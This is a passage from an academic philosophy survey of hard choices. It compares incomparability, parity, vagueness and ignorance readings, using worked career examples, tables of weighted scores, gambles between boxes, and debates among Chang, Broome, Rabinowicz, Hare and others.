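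The same formula applies to careers. Suppose that banking with the bonus scores 10 for pay and 4 for interest, banking without the bonus scores 9.9 and 4, and design scores 4 and 7.3. Suppose also that the weight on pay is vague, with any value from 0.5 to 0.6 admissible.

| Weight on pay | Banking with the bonus | Banking without the bonus | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 8.95 | 9.3 |
| 0.6 | 10.0 | 9.94 | 9.7 |

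Design beats both banking jobs at the lower weight and loses to both at the higher one, so how it compares with either is vague. But banking with the bonus beats banking without it at every weight, so it is definitely the better banking job. Vagueness in one number is therefore enough to produce the pattern that the small-improvement argument relies on. If banking scored 13 for pay, it would beat design at both weights. This is why large advantages are easy to recognise even when the options are very different.

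The formula also explains why different careers are so rarely equally good. Two careers are definitely equal only if they tie at every admissible weight. Design and banking with the bonus have different scores for pay, so they tie at only one weight, 0.55.

Elson uses the formula to answer Raz, who traced most incomparability to the fact that how much each criterion contributes to value is incompletely defined. Raz treated the ordinary vagueness of language as a separate and less important source. But an incompletely defined contribution seems to be the same thing as a vague exchange rate, so Raz would need to explain how the two differ.

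One objection is that some comparisons may have no exchange rate, vague or precise. In a competition with several races, we might know only the order in which the athletes finished. If one athlete wins the first race and another wins the second, nothing would settle who is better overall, even though no weight is vague. Elson accepts that a standard with no exchange rate would produce real incomparability, but doubts that anyone uses one. Competitions award points for finishing positions, which creates an exchange rate. Without one, no athlete would be better overall unless she did at least as well in every race, which few people would accept.

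Chang does not accept that uncertainty about weights is evidence of vagueness. For instance, we need moral argument to decide how much liberty counts against equality when judging whether a policy is just. People who disagree about this have rival conceptions of justice, not just equally good ways to make a word precise. The same may be true of weighing pay against interest in a career. But moral argument does not always lead to a precise number. We might conclude that pay matters about half as much as interest, with nothing further to say about whether the exact figure is 0.5 or 0.6. Chang's objection is much less convincing for the imprecision that remains after the argument, and that imprecision may be all Elson needs.

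Chang also argues that hard cases do not feel like vague ones. People tend to say that it is unclear whether a borderline bald man is bald, whereas she thinks that people comparing two very different careers judge that neither is better and do not say that it is unclear. But "neither is better" has the same ambiguity as the "not" in the small-improvement argument. Chang needs the stronger meaning, that "the first is better" and "the second is better" are both definitely false, and people's reactions to an example are probably not precise enough to establish that.

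Elson's account, too, has an awkward consequence, because it counts every vague evaluative comparison as a gap, including the one between Alf and Beth. Someone hiring a philosopher would not find that choice hard, since Alf is at least as good as Beth on every sharpening and hiring him cannot be a mistake. Elson accepts this consequence because it may still be unclear whether hiring Beth would be permissible.

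### The logic of "more than"

Another argument against a hard zone comes from the study of language. In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) argue that every comparative in natural language obeys a principle they call Comparability: if each of two things is at least as F as itself, then one of them is at least as F as the other. This condition excludes cases where the word does not apply, such as the taste of the number four. If the principle is correct, "neither better, nor worse, nor equally good" is never true of two careers.

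Dorr and colleagues look for patterns of inference that hold whatever the adjective means. To support the transitivity of comparatives, they borrow an example from the philosopher Samuel Wheeler. Suppose someone invents the word "glof" and says truly that John is glofer than Mary and that Mary is glofer than Fred. We can infer that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. So transitivity seems to belong to the logic of comparatives, and not to particular subjects such as height or goodness. They argue that Comparability also belongs to that logic, because we need it to explain why several other inferences seem obviously valid, and because denying it would have absurd consequences.

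One set of their arguments uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which says that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Flanigan and Halstead relied on the same idea in comparing Elton and Freddie. The principle makes trouble for a hard zone. Suppose that banking careers paying $100,000 and $150,000 are both incomparable with design, and that by some reasonable standard the better-paid one is a good career and the other is not. Design either meets that standard or does not. If it does, it is better than the $100,000 career, and if it does not, it is worse than the $150,000 career. Either way, one of the two supposed gaps disappears. To keep both, an incomparabilist must say that no reasonable standard for a good career separates the two banking jobs, despite the $50,000 difference in pay.

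Carlson and Risberg (2025), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments that start from Strong Monotonicity. The principle is questionable when the options differ in kind. Suppose a banking career just qualifies as good because of its salary, while a design career that is interesting but insecure just fails to qualify. Someone who already doubts that the two careers can be compared has little reason to accept that banking must be better. But Dorr and colleagues also have arguments for Comparability that do not use this principle.

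In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues say that linguists who study gradable adjectives widely assume Comparability, while many philosophers reject it. The linguists' assumption is some evidence that Comparability fits ordinary usage, although a theory designed mainly for words like "tall" may not have been tested much on words like "creative". Dorr and colleagues also draw controversial conclusions from Comparability about preference, belief and choice, and they acknowledge that anyone who finds those conclusions unacceptable may treat them as further reasons to reject Comparability.

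Their position is stronger than Broome's in one respect, since he allows that some comparatives may have a hard zone even if "better" does not. It would rule out both incomparability and parity, but it would not decide between Broome and the epistemicists, who also accept Comparability. It therefore supports the vagueness reading less than it seems to.

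## Do the three readings differ once they are written as sets of complete rankings?

The three readings disagree about what a gap is, but all of them can be represented by a set of complete rankings of the same options. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in every member of the set, and two options are equally good if they tie in every member. In a gap, each option ranks higher than the other in some members. Rabinowicz traces the idea to Sen's 1973 work on inequality, in which each ranking reflected different value commitments and one option counted as definitely better than another only if it ranked higher in all of them.

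### Three jobs and a range of weights

Suppose each career has one score for creativity and one for money. Design (D) scores 8 and 3, banking with the bonus (B) scores 3 and 8, and banking without it (B-minus) scores 3 and 7.5. If creativity has weight *w* and money has the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, the overall scores are:

- D: 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*
- B: 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 5*w*
- B-minus: 3*w* + 7.5(1 − *w*) = 7.5 − 4.5*w*

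Let *w* be any weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Elson used a range like this to explain gaps as vagueness, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the reason for the range.

D beats B only when *w* is above 0.5, and it beats B-minus only when *w* is above about 0.474. B beats B-minus at every weight.

| Weight on creativity | D | B | B-minus | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.70 | B, B-minus, D |
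| 0.48 | 5.40 | 5.60 | 5.34 | B, D, B-minus |
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.80 | D, B, B-minus |

All three strict completions of the ordering occur, and each of the two completions with ties occurs at a single weight. B is better than B-minus because it ranks higher in every completion. D ranks above each banking job in some completions and below it in others, so there is a gap between D and each of them.

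The set of rankings contains more information than the incomplete ordering, because different sets can produce the same ordering. If 0.4 and 0.6 were the only weights allowed, B would still be better than B-minus and D would still be in a gap with both, but no ranking would put D between them.

### What is each ranking in the set?

For an incomparabilist, the incomplete ordering comes first and the rankings are only a way to describe it. A theorem that the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 guarantees that this description is always available. It states that every transitive ordering with unranked pairs has a completion. (Ties make no difference, since we can treat equally good options as one.)

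For a finite set of options, we can prove this by taking an unranked pair, such as D and B, and ranking D above B. Transitivity then requires everything at or above D to rank above everything at or below B, so D must also rank above B-minus. This could cause a contradiction only if B already ranked above D, and it did not. Repeating the step for each pair that is still unranked gives a complete ranking. We could also have ranked B above D, so each gap can be filled either way, and the only comparisons common to all the completions are those in the original ordering.

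Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a related result about preferences over gambles in 2004. The preferences must be transitive and continuous and satisfy the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed with a third in the same proportion. Even if such preferences are incomplete, some set of utility functions represents them, meaning that a person weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. In the career example, each weight gives one utility function.

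Neither theorem is evidence for incomparability, since both apply to any incomplete ordering. They show that an incomparabilist can use the model without believing that any ranking in it is a sensible view about careers.

On the parity reading, each ranking can have a meaning of its own. In Rabinowicz's model, described earlier, each one is a preference ordering that a person may permissibly have. Someone who gives creativity a weight of 0.6 prefers design, someone who gives it 0.4 prefers banking, and neither is making a mistake. By "preference", Rabinowicz means a disposition to choose, not a judgement that one option is better. If it were a judgement, anyone who knew that the two careers were on a par would be wrong to prefer either, and the analysis would define "better" in terms of itself.

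Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the permissible orderings to a jury. One option is better than another if the jury unanimously ranks it higher. When the jury is split, the size of the majority can show how close an option comes to being better. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 counts equally, half the jury ranks D above B and about 63% rank it above B-minus. But nothing in the example justifies counting the weights equally.

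Rabinowicz also allows permissible orderings to have gaps, which makes his model richer than a set of complete rankings. Given two options, a person can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have a gap, which means having neither a preference nor indifference. Any combination of these four attitudes might be permissible, provided at least one is, which gives 15 possible relations between the options. For example, they are equally good if only indifference is permissible, and incomparable if only a gap is.

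This definition of incomparability is much stricter than Raz's. Raz thought there was sufficient reason to choose either of two incomparable careers. A person could then presumably prefer either one, so Rabinowicz would say that they are on a par. If two options are incomparable in Rabinowicz's sense, completions still exist by Szpilrajn's theorem, but none of them is a ranking that anyone may hold. Rabinowicz is not sure there are real cases. His most promising candidates are tragic dilemmas in which a mother must choose which of her children to save.

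On Broome's reading, the rankings in the set are sharpenings of "better". The set itself can also be vague on the parity reading, since Rabinowicz allows vagueness about which preferences are permissible.

### "One is better or they are equal"

The readings differ on whether the statement "D is better than B, or B is better than D, or they are equally good" is true. If the weights are sharpenings, the statement is definitely true although none of its three parts is definitely true, as in Broome's colour example. If the weights represent permissible preferences, D is not better than B, because nobody is required to prefer D. The other two parts are false for similar reasons, so the whole statement is false, as it is on the incomparability reading.

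| Reading | What each ranking is | "D is better than B" | "One is better or they are equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | Part of a description, with no standing of its own | False | False |
| Parity | A permissible preference | False | False |
| Vagueness | A sharpening of "better" | Neither true nor false | Definitely true |
| Ignorance | A ranking that may be the true one | True or false, but we do not know which | True |

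Carlson's example of two philosophers, Alf and Beth, shows another difference. Alf ranks above Beth in some rankings and ties with her in the rest. If these rankings are permissible preferences and not sharpenings, he is neither better than Beth nor equally good, although everyone must either prefer him or be indifferent. Rabinowicz thinks Alf would still count as at least as good as Beth. He concludes that philosophers are wrong to define "at least as good as" as "better or equally good". Under the usual definitions, Alf would then be better than Beth, so this part of Rabinowicz's model does not fit them.

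### A bonus in one of two closed boxes

So far, the readings differ in how they describe a gap. The difference matters in practice when people choose between gambles. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) discusses someone who has no preference between two items and still has none after either one is mildly "sweetened". He asks what she should do when she doesn't know which item she would get.

Suppose a fair coin toss has placed a contract for D in one of two closed boxes and a contract for B in the other. The left box also contains a bonus that adds 0.1 to the overall score of the job inside, whatever the weight. At every weight, the right box has an expected score of 5.5, the average of 3 + 5*w* and 8 − 5*w*, and the left box has an expected score of 5.6.

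Yet however the coin fell, the comparison is a gap, so the contents of the left box are not better than those of the right. The left box beats the right only when *w* is above 0.49 if it holds D, and only when *w* is below 0.51 if it holds B.

| Weight on creativity | Left box's lead if it holds D | Left box's lead if it holds B | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.9 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
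| 0.6 | +1.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |

Hare thinks it would be irrational to take the right box. Each box offers an even chance of either career, so every reason the chooser has to take the right box is also a reason to take the left one, and the left box has the bonus as well. He considers but rejects the opposing idea that we should defer to what we would prefer if we knew how the coin had fallen. If we knew, we would have no preference between the boxes.

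In his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Rabinowicz argues that the left box is the better option, not just the rational choice. He imagines a third box, without a bonus, that always holds the same career as the left box. The left box is better than this third box however the coin fell. The third box differs from the right box only in which career goes with heads and which with tails. Since heads and tails are equally likely, Rabinowicz holds that switching them cannot change an option's value, so the third box and the right box are equally good. The left box is therefore better than the right one.

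He also has an argument that does not need numerical scores. D and B are the careers in design and banking, and D-plus and B-plus are the same careers with the bonus. Suppose someone ranks them D-plus, D, B-plus, B. If the left box holds design, she gets her first choice instead of her fourth by taking it. If it holds banking, she gets her third choice instead of her second. The possible gain covers the whole ranking, including the one step she could lose, so the gain is larger on any scale that fits the ranking. The same holds if she ranks both banking options above both design options. In every other complete ranking that puts each career with the bonus above the same career without it, the left box is at least as good however the coin lands, and better for at least one result.

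In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield object that an argument by Hare that also switches outcomes this way works only if the two states are equally probable. Rabinowicz does not think this is a problem. With the numbers used here, the left box still has the higher expected score at every weight if the probability that it holds design is between 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, there is a gap between the boxes themselves. This is sensible, because someone who knows that one box is much more likely to hold design is close to facing the original choice between the careers.

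### Is it permissible to leave the bonus?

Bales and colleagues think taking either box is rational. They defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits any action whose outcome would not be worse than an alternative's in any state. Taking the right box meets this condition.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, reaches the same conclusion with a different example. A donor is choosing between two programmes that are on a par, meals for homeless people and arts classes in a poor school. She has to deliver the money by hand, but she has forgotten which programme's office is to the east and which is to the west. If she goes east, she can also help a traveller with a heavy suitcase. Going east therefore has the higher expected value on every admissible way of scoring the outcomes. Schoenfield thinks she may still go west, because she knows that neither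 direction will lead to a better outcome.

She argues that expected value matters only because value does. When people know that neither option will bring about more value, it would be pointless for a theory to require one of them. She compares this to a doctor recommending spinach over kale when everyone knows that neither would make the patient healthier than the other. She replies to Hare's point about reasons that the donor could have a reason to go west that isn't also a reason to go east, because by going west the donor would help whichever programme is there.

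The doctor's advice seems pointless because we naturally assume that the two vegetables are equally healthy. The donor's options differ. By going east she certainly helps the traveller, and she does not know of anything she would lose. The outcome will not be better overall than if she had gone west, but Rabinowicz shows that what is true however a coin lands need not be true of the gamble. A dollar bet on heads and a dollar bet on tails are equally good before the toss, although their outcomes will not be equally good whichever way the coin lands. This does not refute Schoenfield's principle, but the principle needs more support than the fact that neither outcome will be better.

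Ryan Doody objects that choosing by expected score can require an option that is no better than the alternative and may turn out worse. A variant with three equally likely draws shows how this can happen:

| Draw | Left box | Right box | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | D with a bonus of 0.2 | B | Gap |
| Second | B with a bonus of 0.2 | D | Gap |
| Third | B-minus | B | Right box is better |

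The left box is never better than the right and is worse on the third draw. But the left box's bonuses total 0.4, while B beats B-minus by at most 0.3, so the left box still has the higher expected score at every weight. This case is more awkward for Hare than the original because the right box is definitely better on one draw.

The right box is not necessarily better just because it is better on one draw and not worse on the others. Hedden argues against a similar principle about people, on which one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone else. He shows that this principle produces cycles of betterness, and says that some influential arguments about parity and uncertainty depend on the principle. We can use the careers to construct such a cycle for gambles. Let D-minus be a slightly worse design job that is in a gap with both banking jobs, and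 let a coin toss decide what each of four tickets yields.

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | D-minus |
| 2 | B-minus | B |
| 3 | D | B-minus |
| 4 | D-minus | D |

Each ticket is better than the next if the coin lands one way and not worse if it lands the other, and ticket 4 compares the same way with ticket 1. The principle would therefore make every ticket better than itself, by transitivity. Doody's objection needs only the weaker principle that people may refuse an option that cannot turn out better and might turn out worse.

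### Does vagueness make the choice easier?

Schoenfield's argument assumes that parity exists. She suggests that the difficulty may be a reason to reject parity, but she doubts that reading gaps as vagueness would help. She asks how it can be definitely true that one of the actions is obligatory if it is certain that neither outcome is definitely better.

Broome's reading gives a good answer to this question. The chooser knows only that it is vague which box has the better contents, not that neither does. At any weight above 0.49, the left box has the better contents if it holds design, and at any weight below 0.51, it has the better contents if it holds banking. So it is definitely true that the left box has the better contents on at least one side of the coin, although it is vague which side. Schoenfield's principle covers people who are certain that neither option will bring about more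 value, and on Broome's reading the chooser isn't certain of that. Every sharpening gives her a complete ranking with a higher expected score for the left box. On the parity reading, it is false that the left box has the better contents on at least one side of the coin. An epistemicist can give similar advice to Broome's, since the left box has the higher expected score whichever weight is the true one.

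Broome's reading therefore handles the choice without revising decision theory. Defenders of parity have to choose between using expected value at every weight, as Hare and Rabinowicz do, and holding that an option can't be required unless it might turn out better, as Schoenfield and Bales and colleagues do. This favours vagueness only modestly, because parity could complicate decision theory and still be true.

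### When neither prize beats the sure thing

Replacing one of the gambles with a certain outcome makes the problem harder. Suppose a career in teaching scores 5.4 for both creativity and money, and therefore 5.4 overall at every weight. There is a gap between teaching and each of D and B, since D beats it only when *w* is above 0.48 and B beats it only when *w* is below 0.52. But an even chance of D or B has an expected score of 5.5 at every weight. So the model ranks the gamble above teaching, although it ranks neither D nor B above teaching.

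In Hare's problem, the left box could at least contain design with the bonus, which is better than design without it. Here, no possible result of the gamble is better than any possible result of the alternative. Lederman (2023) discusses an axiom called Negative Dominance, which rules this out. Under this axiom, a person who prefers one gamble to another must also prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The axiom holds whenever preferences are complete, but Lederman shows that it conflicts with independence and other plausible axioms when preferences are incomplete. He develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence.

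Rabinowicz's arguments do not help here, because switching outcomes can't turn teaching into a gamble on the other two careers, and comparing places in a ranking can't show that a possible gain outweighs a possible loss. The verdict depends on exactly how far apart the scores are. If teaching scored 5.6, it would rank above the gamble at every weight, though it would still be in a gap with both D and B. Those who read the gaps as vagueness can accept the verdict. On every sharpening, at least one of D and B is better than teaching, so it is definitely true that the gamble might lead to something better, though it is vague which career that is. Defenders of parity can't say this. They have to reject Negative Dominance or stop treating each permissible weight as an ordinary utility function for gambles.

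### When nobody may fill the gap

Rabinowicz's defence of taking the bonus also depends on people being permitted to fill the gap. A person with no preference between the careers might object that his argument about complete rankings does not apply to her. Rabinowicz replies that if she may fill her gaps in various ways, her preferences should be exactly those that all the permissible completions share. Every permissible completion ranks the left box above the right one, so she should prefer the left box too.

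This reply cannot be used for options that are incomparable in his strict sense. Rabinowicz adapts an example from Bales and colleagues in which either a person's mother or her father will die very painfully. He thinks it may be impermissible to prefer either death. Indifference also seems wrong, because an indifferent person would have to prefer her mother's death to her father's if her mother's were slightly less painful. If so, the only permissible attitude is to neither prefer one death nor be indifferent between them.

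Now suppose that a fair coin decides which parent dies. There are two ways to assign the parents to heads and tails. Switching equally likely outcomes should make no difference, so the two assignments seem equally good. But however the coin falls, the outcomes of the two assignments are incomparable, which suggests that the assignments are incomparable too, and they can't be both incomparable and equally good. Rabinowicz finds each principle compelling and says he does not know how to resolve the paradox.

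An incomparabilist who accepts the independence axiom, and who thinks an action's value depends only on the chances it gives of each outcome, has to favor the switch. On those assumptions, making either parent's death less painful also makes the gamble better. But the same assumptions imply that two actions can be equally good even though their outcomes are incomparable however the coin lands.

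## Does settling a hard case by fiat settle it, and may one end up worse off?

Choices between gambles slightly favour the vagueness reading, but Chang has two arguments against it that don't involve gambles. The first is that people can settle a borderline case by arbitrary stipulation, but not a hard case. The second concerns people who make a series of choices and end up with something worse than they could have had. On the vagueness reading, they must have made a mistake, but Chang thinks they need not have.

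### Calling a man bald

If it is vague whether a man is bald, anyone who needs an answer can stipulate one. On a supervaluational account, this means choosing one sharpening of "bald", and nothing in the language favours one admissible sharpening over another. No further question remains after the choice. But suppose someone who can't decide between banking and design stipulates that banking is the better career. Chang thinks this settles nothing, because how the two careers compare remains as open as before. She calls this open question the resolutional remainder.

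She sets aside outside reasons for giving one answer, such as a million-dollar reward, since those could settle either kind of case. Her argument also covers vagueness in the world, if there is any. It may be indeterminate whether a droplet of water is part of a cloud, however precisely we use our words, but we can still arbitrarily treat it as part of the cloud.

*Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu 2011) quotes and criticises an earlier version of the argument, in which two people, Jack and Jill, know all the relevant facts and have to sort items into two piles according to whether a word applies. When they come to Herbert, a borderline bald man, each could toss a coin. If Jack puts him in the "bald" pile and Jill puts him in the other, they have made different arbitrary decisions but do not really disagree. Next, they have to say whether keeping a certain promise is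 morally better than bringing about great happiness. Chang thinks a coin toss would be unacceptable here, and that if Jack and Jill give different answers, they genuinely disagree.

Parity would explain the difference. If banking and design are on a par, it is false that banking is better, and stipulating a falsehood does not settle how they compare. But incomparability would explain it equally well, since stipulation can't make one of two incomparable careers better either. The test is therefore at most evidence against vagueness, and gives no reason to prefer parity to incomparability.

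Chang accepts that evaluative words can be vague. If someone adds perfume to excrement one drop at a time, the mixture will eventually stop smelling disgusting, and where we draw the line is arbitrary. She thinks vagueness is most plausible when we have to draw a line among very similar things, which is not what we do when we compare two very different careers. But a hard case can also involve such a line, as in the earlier series of banking careers that differ only in salary.

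### Is it only that more is at stake?

Constantinescu replies that stipulation seems worse in hard cases only because more depends on them. He imagines that Jack and Jill's boss intends to kill everyone they sort as bald. Herbert is still a borderline case, but how they sort him now matters a great deal. The importance of a decision can make it feel less arbitrary even though the word is just as vague. Reuter and Messerli's coin-toss results fit this explanation, since people accepted a coin less often when more depended on the choice.

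Constantinescu also suggests that Chang's test would count against parity. If two options are on a par, it seems not to matter which one people choose, so Jack and Jill could toss a coin after all. Chang denies that options on a par are interchangeable, and she has a theory, discussed below, of what people can do instead.

*Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* (Williams 2016) describes a case with high stakes and no conflict between values. Alpha is about to step into a machine that will scramble her mind and body so thoroughly that it will be indeterminate whether the person who steps out, Omega, is still Alpha. Alpha will receive some luxuries now, and in return she must choose who will do hard labour later: Omega or Beta, who is definitely somebody else. Omega would have to work twice as hard as Beta and for twice as long.

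If Alpha is Omega, she ought to choose Omega, because then the person who had the luxuries will do the work. If she is not, she ought to choose Beta, who would suffer less. Since it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, it is also indeterminate what she ought to do. But she can't settle the matter by stipulating that she is Omega, and tossing a coin would be callous.

Williams also explains why doubts persist in such cases. By choosing, Alpha in effect commits herself to an answer, but she knows she reached it arbitrarily. Someone else in her position could follow the same procedure and reach the opposite answer. Each would have to judge that the other was wrong, so both would have to admit the procedure is unreliable. People who know they formed a belief unreliably keep wanting to reopen the question, and when the stakes are high they feel what Williams calls angst. In an exact tie, by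 contrast, two people who can each save only one of two cats from a fire may grieve for the cat they left behind, but neither will think the other chose wrongly.

Chang answers that such explanations are about the wrong thing, because the resolutional remainder is a fact about value, "a state in the world, not in us". In her view, someone who stipulates that banking is better and feels no angst about it has still not settled how the careers compare. (She admits that she may have caused the misunderstanding by writing earlier of "perplexity" that persists.) The remainder doesn't depend on the stakes either. A primary school teacher who can't decide which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful may stipulate that it is Timmy's. According to Chang, the question remains open, even though the answer hardly matters.

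Chang reports a different objection from Ryan Wasserman, who thought that the idea of a remainder presupposes that one of the three standard relations holds and we do not know which. Chang replies that it presupposes only that how the options compare is still an open question, and the answer may be that they are on a par. This seems right, since the answer to an open question need not be one of the three standard relations.

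The finger paintings are Chang's best example because so little depends on them, but they may not differ from Herbert's case. If the teacher adopts a more precise meaning of "more beautiful", she settles which painting is more beautiful in that sense, but not in the ordinary sense. Similarly, choosing a more precise meaning of "bald" leaves Herbert a borderline case in the ordinary sense. This matters more for "better" than for "bald", because what we ought to choose depends on the ordinary sense of "better", whereas we have no further use for the ordinary sense of "bald".

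Chang anticipates the suggestion that evaluative words are special, and says its defenders would have to explain why stipulation settles other vague questions but not evaluative ones. One possible explanation is that evaluative concepts are "essentially contested", W. B. Gallie's term for concepts that are by nature open to further debate. She adds that if stipulation fails to remove the supposed vagueness of a hard case, vagueness no longer helps to explain why the case is hard.

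The example of Alpha answers both points well. Whether she is Omega is not itself an evaluative question, yet stipulation can't settle what she ought to do, because that depends on whether she really is Omega. The indeterminacy is also clearly what makes her decision hard, since without it she would know whom to choose.

If people do keep wondering whether they chose rightly, the vagueness reading explains this slightly better than parity does. On Williams's account, an option in a hard case is permissible only in the weak sense that it is not definitely wrong, so the person who chose it can still wonder whether it was wrong. If two options are on a par, choosing either is definitely permissible. Chang says that once we allow for parity, we can tell relatively easily how the options in a hard case compare. Someone who accepts that two careers are on a par would then have no question left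 about how they compare.

### Losing the bonus in two steps

Chang's second argument starts from a rule she attributes to vagueness theorists, which lets people in a hard case stipulate that either option is better and choose it. Suppose a person can have banking with the bonus (B) or design (D). She stipulates that design is better and takes it. Someone then offers to exchange it for banking without the bonus (B-minus). This is also a hard case, so she stipulates that B-minus is better and swaps. She followed the rule both times but ended up with B-minus when she could have had B.

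Chang calls this normative leakage. She compares it to the "money pump" of decision theory, in which a person with cyclical preferences pays for each of a series of swaps and ends up with what they had at the start, but less money.

On the vagueness reading, one can't apply the rule separately to each choice. With the scores used earlier, D beats B only if the weight on creativity is above 0.5, and B-minus beats D only if that weight is below about 0.474.

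| Weight on creativity | Taking D instead of B | Swapping D for B-minus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.474 | Mistake | Right |
| 0.474 to 0.5 | Mistake | Mistake |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Right | Mistake |

No single sharpening allows both choices. At each of the two boundary weights, one choice is between tied options and so is not a mistake, but the other still is. So she definitely made at least one mistake, although neither choice was definitely a mistake. The same is true of someone who calls one borderline man bald and then says that a man with slightly less hair is not bald.

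Williams calls this effect "binding", because a person who resolves one hard case has fewer consistent ways to resolve the next. Chang agrees that this follows from the vagueness reading, since someone who used a different weight for each choice would be using "better" in different senses. But she thinks this counts against that reading, because people can end up worse off through their choices in hard cases without making a mistake.

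To show why, she imagines Easy World, where people always see at once which option is better or that two are equally good. They would never have to decide anything for themselves, because the facts about value would determine every choice. The same would be true of Challenging World, where people have to work hard to discover those facts. Our world has hard cases, which leave room for people to determine the direction of their own lives. They can try one path and then change to another, even if they lose something by switching. Chang calls this the freedom to "leak normativity" and writes that it is what hard cases are for.

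This describes well why hard cases matter, but it does not show that leakage is permissible. On the vagueness reading, too, the facts leave the choice between banking and design open, and a person can decide for herself. She lacks only the freedom to combine her choices in any way she likes. Chang needs to show that people must have that further freedom in order to direct their own lives, and Easy World does not show this.

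Chang also says that people may leak value only when their options really are on a par, and that too much leakage would undermine rational agency. But this limit is hard to apply. Suppose that after B-minus the person can take a design job scoring 7.5 for creativity instead of 8, then a banking job scoring 7 for money, and so on, with each job half a point below the last one of its kind. Every choice is between two jobs in a gap, but after 14 choices she has a banking job that scores 4.5 for money instead of 8. If the limit applies only to the two jobs in each choice, she has done nothing wrong. If it also applies to jobs she turned down earlier, it rules out Chang's original example, because B-minus is not on a par with B. Chang could set the limit somewhere in between, but parity alone doesn't determine where.

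Her view of such sequences seems to have changed. As Williams points out, in 2005 she used a sequence with the same structure to argue that a person's other choices must constrain which of two options on a par that person may choose. In her later chapter, earlier choices can still constrain later ones, but only if the person committed herself to something when making them.

### Creating a reason by commitment

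In place of stipulation, Chang proposes that a person facing two options on a par may commit to one of them, or to one of its features, and so create a new reason to choose it. She may instead "drift", which means choosing an option for reasons it already has without committing to it.

Chang describes committing to something as putting oneself behind it, as people do in friendship, love and personal projects. Someone who commits to the autonomy that a design career offers gains a new reason to choose design, which may now be the career she has most reason to choose. Unlike a stipulation, which only asserts a result, a commitment changes how the options compare. It is an act of will, and no reason requires her to make one commitment rather than another. Chang thinks this explains why hard choices remain hard even for people who know that the options are on a par. They have no further comparison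 to discover, but committing to something is difficult.

Commitment can prevent leakage. If the person commits to autonomy when she chooses design, design may become better than both banking jobs, and she should then refuse to swap it for B-minus. But if she drifts into design, she may later commit to the money she would earn in banking. This could make B-minus better than design, and on Chang's view she can then swap without making a mistake.

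This power probably does not depend on parity. Among the admissible weights, banking with the bonus has its largest lead at 0.4, where it scores 6 and design scores 5. A commitment that added more than one point to design would therefore make design better on every sharpening. So if people can create reasons this way, they can do it whether the gap is a case of parity or of vagueness.

Chang's objection to Raz's appeal to wants also applies to her own view. A commitment to design explains why someone should stay in it, but not why she made that commitment. Chang can reply that neither commitment was the right one to make, because the careers were on a par, but Raz can say the same about wants.

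### Sartre's student on two successive days

In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, John Broome presents leakage as a puzzle about Sartre's student and argues that vagueness solves it best. He counts everything relevant, including national honour and the student's duties to his mother, as part of how good the options are. He then assumes that when there are only two options, choosing either one is permissible unless the other is better.

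On the first day, the student can stay with his mother or travel to Britain by a fairly safe route, and he stays. By the next day, the safe route has closed. He can still stay or take a more dangerous route, and he goes. If he had had all three options at once, he definitely ought not to have chosen the dangerous route. But he did not choose the worse of his two options on either day. Broome thinks something should protect him from this result, and asks what it could be.

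If the options are hard incommensurate, both choices were definitely permissible, so the protection has to come from somewhere else. Broome earlier suggested that it comes from intentions. When the student decides to stay, he forms an intention to stay, and intentions tend to last. Broome later added that it is irrational to drop an intention without thinking about it. But this protection is weak, because the student may think again on the second day and rationally change his mind.

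A second solution uses Chang's idea of commitment, though Broome does not believe she has offered it as an answer to this puzzle. If the student commits himself to his mother on the first day, staying may become better than leaving by either route, and leaving on the second day would then be a mistake. Broome's first objection is that the student still has to weigh the value he has created against other values, and the result may be another gap. Only a total commitment to a single value would rule this out, and few people have one. We can therefore suppose that the student has already made all his commitments and still faces a gap.

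Broome also objects that the student may simply drift, as Chang accepts. It is implausible that a rational person must make a commitment before choosing. Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not choose between two bales of hay, was not rational. These objections show that the power to create reasons does not reliably protect anyone from leakage, though not that people lack this power. Chang would accept that conclusion because she does not think that people always need protection.

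Rabinowicz has a third solution. On his account, the student may prefer staying to the safe route, or the dangerous route to staying, but not both. He must prefer the safe route to the dangerous one, so having both of the other preferences would create a cycle, which Rabinowicz thinks is impermissible.

Broome asks why cyclic preferences are impermissible. Rabinowicz can't reply that "better than" has no cycles, because he defines "better" in terms of permissible preferences. He could appeal to the money pump, but on that argument cycles are impermissible because they lead to bad results of exactly this kind, which is what he has to explain. Rabinowicz also suggests that to prefer one thing to another is to favour it more strongly, and degrees of favouring can't form a cycle. But then the student can't have had all three preferences at once. Either he accidentally chose against his preferences,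 or he changed them overnight, which is permissible.

On the vagueness reading, we need no extra principle to conclude that the student made a mistake. On every sharpening, meaning every admissible way of making "better" precise, either the safe route is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous route. So it is definitely true that one of the student's choices was wrong, though there is usually no answer to which one.

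Broome adds that the error may lie more in one choice than in the other, because permissibility comes in degrees. The better the route, the more permissible it is to leave and the less permissible it is to stay. In the careers example, suppose the original banking job had scored 10 for money. Design would then beat it only at weights above about 0.583, close to the top of the range, so taking design would have been nearly a definite mistake. On Broome's account, someone who later swapped design for B-minus would have made most of her error in the first choice, and the swap could be a reasonable attempt to correct it.

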